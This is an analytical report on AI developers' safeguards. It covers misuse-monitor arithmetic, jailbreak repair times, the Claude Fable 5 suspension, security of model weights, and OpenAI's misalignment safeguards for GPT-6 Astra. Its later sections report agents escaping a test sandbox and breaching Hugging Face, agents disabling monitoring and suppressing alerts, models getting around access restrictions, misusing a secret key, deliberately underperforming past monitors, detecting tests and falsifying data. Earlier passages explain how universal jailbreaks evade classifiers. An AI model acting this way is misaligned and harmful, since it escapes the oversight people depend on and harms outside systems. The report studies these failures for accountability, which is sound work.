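Harmful conversations are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good monitor. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are harmful. The monitor has 95% recall, meaning that it flags 95% of the harmful ones, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag

10 × 0.95 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9.5 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010 conversations.

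On average, only 9.5 of the flagged conversations (0.9%) are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 106 to find one.

If each review takes ten minutes, the 1,010 flagged conversations take 168 hours. A service with ten million conversations a day would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days to keep up. With 100 reviewers, it would fall behind by about 5,300 conversations a day. After a week, a newly flagged conversation would wait almost eight days if staff read them in order.

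The table shows how changes to the monitor would affect this workload.

| Monitoring, per million conversations | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are harmful | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 99% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 hours |
| 95% recall, 0.01% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 18 hours |
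| First monitor, then a second that keeps 90% of the harmful flags and 1% of the harmless ones | 8.6 | 10 | 46% | 3 hours |

The workload depends heavily on the number of false alarms and hardly at all on recall. Adding a second automated check also reduces it greatly, which is presumably why OpenAI does a deeper automated review of risky accounts before any manual one. But the second check discards some real cases, which in this example lowers overall recall from 95% to about 86%.

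An attacker who needs many conversations is easier to catch. If the monitor flags each harmful conversation independently with 95% probability, an attacker has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through three unnoticed. However, a jailbreak that evades the monitor once may well evade it every time, so the real chance could be far higher.

OpenAI reports that the misuse monitors on GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in its test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It chose difficult cases, so the monitors may do better on ordinary misuse. OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate with these figures, so readers can't estimate how many reviewers it needs or how long a flagged conversation waits for review.

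The same arithmetic may help explain why Anthropic found the results of its offline monitoring not actionable enough, though the company did not say that false alarms were the reason.

### How fast developers repair jailbreaks

Developers publish little about how quickly they detect or repair jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that many classifier adjustments would take 1 to 10 days, although its retraining experiment took less than an hour. OpenAI runs a rapid-response program around the clock, and in June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. This staffing shortens the wait before someone reads a report, but neither company has published a target for how long repairs should take.

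OpenAI describes one repair in detail. Its automated red-teaming found a universal jailbreak that left GPT-5.6 Sol almost as capable as before. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI added protections.

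That zero applies only to the one attack. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Fixing jailbreaks one at a time is of limited use if attackers can quickly find new ones.

Suppose an attacker needs D hours to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs R hours to notice and fix it. If this cycle repeats, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction R/(R + D) of the time. If D is 8 hours and R is 72 hours, that fraction is 90%. To cut it to 10%, the developer would have to notice and fix each jailbreak within about 53 minutes, or make each new one take 27 days to find.

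Most attackers would do worse than UK AISI, which could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they might also lose their accounts while trying. Still, the calculation suggests that making jailbreaks hard to find matters at least as much as fixing them quickly.

Outsiders who report jailbreaks also have little control over whether or when developers fix them. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timelines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, so less established researchers may well have a harder time.

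### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute about one jailbreak took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

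The immediate cause of the suspension was an export-control order, which a US official confirmed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had not found its own safeguards insufficient, but the order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a way around them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) describes the technique as a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5. The two models share weights, so both descriptions may refer to the same technique. RANE also reports that the White House worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

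Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

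This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report would not have helped an attacker much. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because results on easy flaws don't show whether the same prompts would have worked on harder ones. Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code, which the company disclosed on June 30. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block exploit development, so the safeguards failed in at least one respect, even if the consequences were minor.

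The government's side is harder to assess. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the national security concern and that, by June 12, the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Agentpedia, citing Axios, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw, while Anthropic disputed how severe it was.

Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. The repair took at most 18 days from the order. This is hard to compare with the earlier estimate of 1 to 10 days because the model was offline and Anthropic was also negotiating with the government.

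Amazon found the bypass, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works, but it does show how fast Anthropic can withdraw a model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison (2026), who had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Shutting a model down within five hours is a powerful last resort, but a developer would rarely want to do it to a model with hundreds of millions of users.

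### A shared rating for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

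The rating adds up scores on the four criteria Anthropic already uses for jailbreaks: ability gained, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. The Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably also be rated CJS-0.

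Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools makes sense because it focuses repairs on the jailbreaks that help attackers most. But the scale, like Anthropic's red-teaming criterion, becomes more lenient as rival models improve. Anthropic also drafted the scale just after a dispute in which this comparison was its main defence, so it would be better if someone else did the scoring.

A shared rating would be most useful if each level came with a deadline for repair. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and much of the harm would have happened by then. OpenAI announced in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating, but it did not name the partners or say whether they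 were developing the same scale.

### Misuse that monitoring caught

The best-known test of monitoring predates Fable 5. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 organizations. The attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

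Monitoring caught a sophisticated group of attackers, but only after they had broken into a small number of their targets. The ten days cover the investigation and exclude any time the attackers were active before Anthropic noticed them. The case didn't contradict Anthropic's ASL-3 verdict, which did not cover hacking, but it weakens any argument that relies on detection alone to prevent cyberattacks.

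Anthropic's later threat report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Like all such reports, it includes only the attackers its developer caught, so a short list of cases could mean either that misuse is rare or that the developer's monitoring misses it.

### Whether monitoring has changed a verdict

None of these cases led Anthropic to withdraw a finding that its safeguards were sufficient. During the Fable 5 suspension, it said that it stood by its strategy and that the model's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market.

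Two days after launch, Anthropic changed a different Fable 5 safeguard, which restricted help with building frontier AI models, because of criticism rather than monitoring. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic explains in its revised system card that the safeguard now passes requests for such help to an Opus model, and the company's apps show the user which model answered.

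In August 2026, Anthropic corrected its published risk rating after discovering that contractors had been using its models without biological classifiers. It made the correction because it had found this gap in its safeguards, not because its monitors had caught misuse. The same fault had also turned off logging, so a lack of alerts is reassuring only if the developer also checks that its monitors are running.

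## Claims about the security of model weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans, and could probably train away its refusals.

A developer also cannot shut down a stolen copy of a model, though it can withdraw a model it has released, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, which would deter many lone attackers but not a criminal group that can rent servers.

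Any conclusion that safeguards are sufficient therefore depends on a claim about the security of the weights. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99% of would-be attackers each year, but there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them at the start of the year, giving every attacker an unprotected model. On average, about 3% of attackers would get help, and theft would account for two-thirds of that. If the other safeguards let through only a tenth as many attackers, the total would still be 2.1%.

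Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could continue training a model that met the ASL-3 Security Standard even if the deployment safeguards weren't ready. If it could not secure a model even with interim measures, it would delete the weights. For models with High ability in AI self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI's framework specifically requires.

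### The attackers Anthropic planned for

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic lists which attackers this means.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
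| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a state |

Anthropic excluded the state programs and the ten or so groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a government with its own weapons scientists, but less convincing if the thief might sell the weights or lose control of them, because a novice could then end up using them.

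The estimate of ten groups also predates models like GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws. If criminals get help from similar models, many more groups will be able to build new attacks. The standard might then exclude a gang because of its hacking ability, even though the gang has no biologists and would gain a great deal from the stolen model.

### The controls

Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and described a few of them in detail.

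Anthropic considers one of these, a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, experimental. A model's weights are very large files, so a low limit would slow a theft and give staff more time to notice and block it. For example, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

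Another control requires a second person to approve access to the weights. The employee who needs them must also log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. The control offers less protection if two employees collude, or if the second person approves requests without checking them carefully.

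Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on company devices. Together with its detection software, this blocks less sophisticated malware. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and extra review of some changes. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time but gives an AI model a small role in protecting the weights.

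Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included sweeping its offices for surveillance devices and using fake model weights as bait for intruders. It described these plans as non-binding and left out details that might help attackers.

The standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would have to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. This percentage measures effort and is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls had exceptions when it declared the standard met. It did not publish how many exceptions there were or what they covered.

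### The change to the insider rule

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has ongoing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an employee's access, not their skill, so an ordinary engineer could qualify.

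Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, its threat model for weapons involves many people getting access to an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. Second, its threat model for AI research involves sabotage by the AI system, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

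Critics objected that outsiders don't know how many employees the exclusion covers. The exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff, depending on what counts as a system that processes weights. They also pointed out that hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic is not well protected against an engineer with access to the weights, it may not be well protected against a criminal who has stolen that engineer's login.

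The second objection is stronger, although the two-person rule partly addresses it. Anthropic's point about the small number of employees is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a single employee who published the weights could give a great many people an unprotected model.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. The timing makes this a reasonable question, but the timing is not evidence that Anthropic was out of compliance. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and explained its reasoning, but not the timing, in its change log. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the approximate number of employees who could request access.

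### Weights on other companies' computers

Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The post notes that the ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, which it takes to include teams at the hosting companies. It concludes that Anthropic is probably not robust to attacks by those teams, and so is probably violating its policy.

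The dispute depends partly on whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders" or as corporate spies. After the 2025 change, the standard covers corporate spies but excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic's definition allows both readings because it refers to access to the systems without specifying that the person must also have permission to access the weights.

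Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insiders. Cloud companies design their systems to keep their own staff away from customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim that its operators have no access to that data. The review is useful independent evidence about Amazon's design, but it does not establish that every machine holding Claude's weights is secure. Attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine also have options that remote hackers lack. The post's conclusion is therefore plausible, but it does not establish that anyone at a cloud company could take the weights.

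### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI requires a similar set of controls for High models, but describes the attackers they must stop only as "external and internal adversaries". This wording does not explicitly exclude insiders, but it makes it hard to show that the controls are inadequate.

OpenAI requires encryption, separated networks, multi-factor authentication and round-the-clock monitoring by on-call staff. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Access to models must be "strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals". Anthropic's two-person rule is firmer because it applies to every employee who needs access to the weights.

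These requirements apply during development as well as after release, which matters because someone could steal a model before the public knows it exists. As of April 2025, OpenAI had specified neither security controls nor other safeguards for Critical models.

OpenAI encrypted the model as one of its protections for internal work on Astra. Encryption protects stored copies from a thief who does not have the key, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the protection also depends on who controls the machines and the keys.

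### RAND's levels and attacks by states

A security standard can also rank defences by the attackers they can stop, as RAND, a US research organization, did in a 2024 report on securing model weights. The report's SL5 standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions with the greatest cyber capabilities. Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

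In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses SL4, the level below, to describe what the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to reach SL4 on its own.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's security recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
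| Helping stronger groups make novel weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Roughly SL4, and protection even against malicious insiders with the most access | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI analyses for threats |

Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons sounds weaker than its ASL-3 standard and resembles the older ASL-2 standard, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. But Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong case that theft of model weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that case could require more than the basic precautions.

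The larger gap is in the other two rows. Anthropic thinks keeping the risk low would probably require security around SL4, including against well-resourced attackers, but it commits only to maintaining ASL-3 protections and pursuing research. It argues that a developer that stopped to build stronger defences might fall behind less careful rivals. Even if that is right, the weights are protected only by the defences Anthropic actually has. A verdict based on these plans is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk in a competitive industry, and does not imply that the weights are safe from a determined state.

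Anthropic says the necessary level of security also depends on which attackers are outside a credible international safety regime. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers would no longer need to treat that state as a threat to their weights. The standard therefore depends partly on diplomacy and on whether governments keep their promises.

By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. A launch is easy to verify, but the projects provide no protection until the research succeeds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that missing its public goals would "reflect poorly" on it. That gives the company some incentive to meet them, but a much weaker one than a requirement to stop training would.

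### Why security is so hard to verify

Outsiders can test a classifier by trying to jailbreak the public product, but they can't legally test the security of model weights by trying to steal them. Developers also have a good reason to withhold details of their security, because a list of network limits, exceptions and alarms would help a thief.

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of security too. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Suppose there was a 5% chance of a theft last year and the developer had a 50% chance of detecting one if it happened. If the developer detected nothing, the chance that a theft occurred falls only to about 2.6%. Outsiders can infer even less, because they don't know how good the detection is or whether the developer would announce a theft.

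Certificates are useful evidence, but they mostly cover general security practice. In 2025, Anthropic held four kinds of certification or attestation: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These are evidence that outside auditors examined how the company manages security or AI. They don't establish that an organized crime group would fail to steal Claude's weights, which is closer to what the ASL-3 standard requires.

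An audit designed around particular attackers would be more informative. The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to plan audits, which it expected to include attacks by leading independent testers and checks on a sample of controls. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements. But it did not name the auditors or publish their findings, and reviewing a design can't establish that the controls work in practice.

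The standard requires Anthropic to share audit findings with its management. OpenAI goes further and promises to publish a summary of the findings, repairs and key measurements from its security audits. Such a summary could be useful without exposing any weaknesses, for example by reporting whether hired testers reached the weights and how quickly staff noticed the attempt.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, but neither is mainly a test of security. The roughly annual compliance review examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. The external reviewers of Risk Reports must discuss the overall level of risk and would see security information that the public does not. The policy requires these reviewers to be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour, but doesn't require expertise in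 computer security.

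## Safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself

Most of the safeguards described so far protect against people who want to misuse or steal a model. Developers now also have to consider that a model might do something harmful without being asked. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company.

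OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes cases in which the model gains substantial unauthorized access, evades safety controls, or attacks a live outside system without permission. These can happen during training or testing, before the public can use the model. OpenAI also warns in its framework that a model able to bypass its sandbox or monitors could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

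### Five claims about a misaligned model

OpenAI's framework lists five claims that can support a finding that misalignment safeguards are sufficient.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to establish | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations, even without instructions | Red-teamers build situations that tempt it to deceive or cause harm |
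| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, even vague ones, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Monitors catch a high share of what a deliberately hostile agent does |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Attempts to break through the restrictions |

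As with misuse, OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim. It can't make the first claim for Astra, which developed a browser attack without expert guidance. That claim is the most reassuring, because a model that can't act alone doesn't need to be trustworthy. Restricting Astra's permissions is also of limited use, because people buy it to act in their files and accounts. The decision on Astra's release therefore depends mostly on alignment and oversight. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

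### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Seven months before Astra, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, disagreed about whether OpenAI had to make this argument. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) reported on February 10 that the Midas Project alleged that the safeguards against misalignment were missing and that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law.

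The disagreement is about the table row in OpenAI's framework that covers models at the High level in cybersecurity. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column next to it mentions models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

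According to Fortune, OpenAI holds that the framework requires the safeguards only for High models that also have long-range autonomy. The company said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* maintains that the High classification alone should have triggered the safeguards.

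The framework's text fits the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's. The requirement is unconditional, and the framework already provides for a model that lacks autonomy, since OpenAI can make the first of the five claims and support it with tests. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have to do so before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because there is little reason to guard against autonomous attacks by a model that can't carry them out. But the release of the first model to which a rule might apply is a poor time to clarify that rule.

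No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the February allegation. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. It is also unclear whether an evaluation involving hundreds of agents counts as "large-scale internal deployment". For Astra, at least, OpenAI accepts that its framework requires safeguards for internal use.

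### How Astra behaved in tests

After the breach, OpenAI developed the honeypot test in which Astra ignored an easier planted target. The test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that the agents had been attempting in July. OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, had pursued the honeypot in 56% of tests. In an updated version of the test, Sol pursued it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while Astra again made no attempt.

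Astra left the easier target alone even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to resemble this test, although it did penalize cheating on other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that Astra learned to avoid cheating in general.

Astra also does better on the other tests, but not all of its scores are perfect. OpenAI ran these tests without its full production safeguards, so they measure the model's own behaviour.

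| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 0% |

The 19% mostly concerns low-stakes situations, but it is a reason not to generalize from the zeros. OpenAI's September 1 announcement gave results only for the honeypot and the automated reviewer, the two tests in which Astra performed perfectly.

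UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges suggest one reason for the difference between tests. In results it contributed to Astra's system card, the institute saw malicious out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra may be better at obeying clear rules than at working out what its users would object to. In the framework's terms, the evidence is stronger for instruction alignment than for value alignment.

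OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn, and used an AI model to simulate the tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, compared with 73 times for Sol.

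If the two models had the same true rate, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But at Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would still produce about 630 such flags. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

The simulation covered only one turn per task, and problems may accumulate over longer periods. On September 29, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In a test with a series of related tasks, 8.6% of runs included a moderate violation of the agent's authority when five tasks separated the first from the last, and 19.7% did with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations in either version.

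A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI still found 57% fewer level 3 flags for Astra after excluding those cases, so suspicion stated in the written reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was more cautious. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, half of Apollo's samples contained signs that the model had detected the test. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

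### Whether monitors would notice

The oversight claim is weaker for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could tell what each model had done. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw the full record generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra.

OpenAI also instructed the models to hide misbehaviour, and the results depended on the kind of misbehaviour:

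- **Sabotage of internal systems:** A specialized monitor with access to the full record caught nearly every successful attempt. OpenAI's production monitor sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority, which is the level that pages the security team.
- **Deliberate underperformance on a test of dangerous knowledge:** A monitor that read the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably.

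The framework suggests testing monitors against a deliberately hostile agent and expecting them to catch a high share of its harmful actions. By that measure, the evidence is fairly good for sabotage but poor for underperformance. The poor evidence on underperformance also matters for OpenAI's capability findings, which could be too low if a model deliberately did badly on the tests.

OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. Such tests show whether Astra can hide, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so without being told. However, OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to avoid detection after merely learning that a monitor was present, which Sol did not do.

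UK AISI found that Astra can also solve harder maths problems than Sol without writing its reasoning down. The difficulty of the problems each model could solve this way, expressed as a length of time, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should still be visible.

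OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's better alignment, but some of that evidence comes from a coding simulation in which OpenAI monitored the chain of thought for misbehaviour, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor were 47% as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, Astra could have received 34 flags and Sol 73 even if they misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far, but a smaller fall would also make Astra look better than it is.

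The honeypot result is less vulnerable to this problem because an attack on the honeypot is easy to see in the model's actions. But OpenAI cautioned on September 9 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and this applies to the honeypot result too. The company wants readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

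### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach is the most serious known case of the kind of harm these safeguards are meant to prevent. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

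In its September 1 post, OpenAI claimed that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach. It based this on "retrospective testing", which it did not describe. The post doesn't give a success rate or mention an outside check. An OpenAI spokesperson has pointed to independent reports on the incident, but that doesn't show that the reports evaluate this claim.

One method would be to run the agents' recorded actions through the production safeguards and see which ones they block. This would be useful evidence, but it could not show what the agents would have tried after being blocked. Even if the safeguards had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each of 700 agents, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one got through. In practice, the first few blocks might have alerted staff, who could have stopped the remaining agents.

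Even if the claim is correct, it is reassuring mainly about customers' use of the models, because it implies that the agents in July were running without the full production safeguards. Developers often switch these safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. During such a test, the public is protected only if the developer has an equally good way to contain the model. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its riskier research, in addition to monitoring Astra's internal work.

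California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the breach "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

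The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI had declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release a month earlier, but that judgment did not cover internal use.

California wants a court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court had ruled on the allegations when Engadget reported the suit.

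### Ratings in place of a pass

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report was about misuse, but its Risk Reports must now rate the company's overall risk. Anthropic can revise such a rating later, as it did in August, whereas OpenAI concluded only that the safeguards for Astra are sufficient.

The two companies nevertheless rely on some of the same safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI analyse the logs for threats, so a decline in monitoring like the one OpenAI found in Astra would weaken Anthropic's case too. In the UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions that reached real targets, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models.

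OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns each new model a level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI disputes the group's interpretation and says it complies with the law. It assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework, which has safeguards against misalignment but no separate rating for loss of control.

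## How safeguard reporting compares in detail with capability reporting

The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 report precise measurements of dangerous capabilities but describe safeguards against misuse mostly in words. The difference is smaller for safeguards against the model's own actions, and some of the most important capability findings are also reported in little detail.

### Astra's exploits and Astra's refusals

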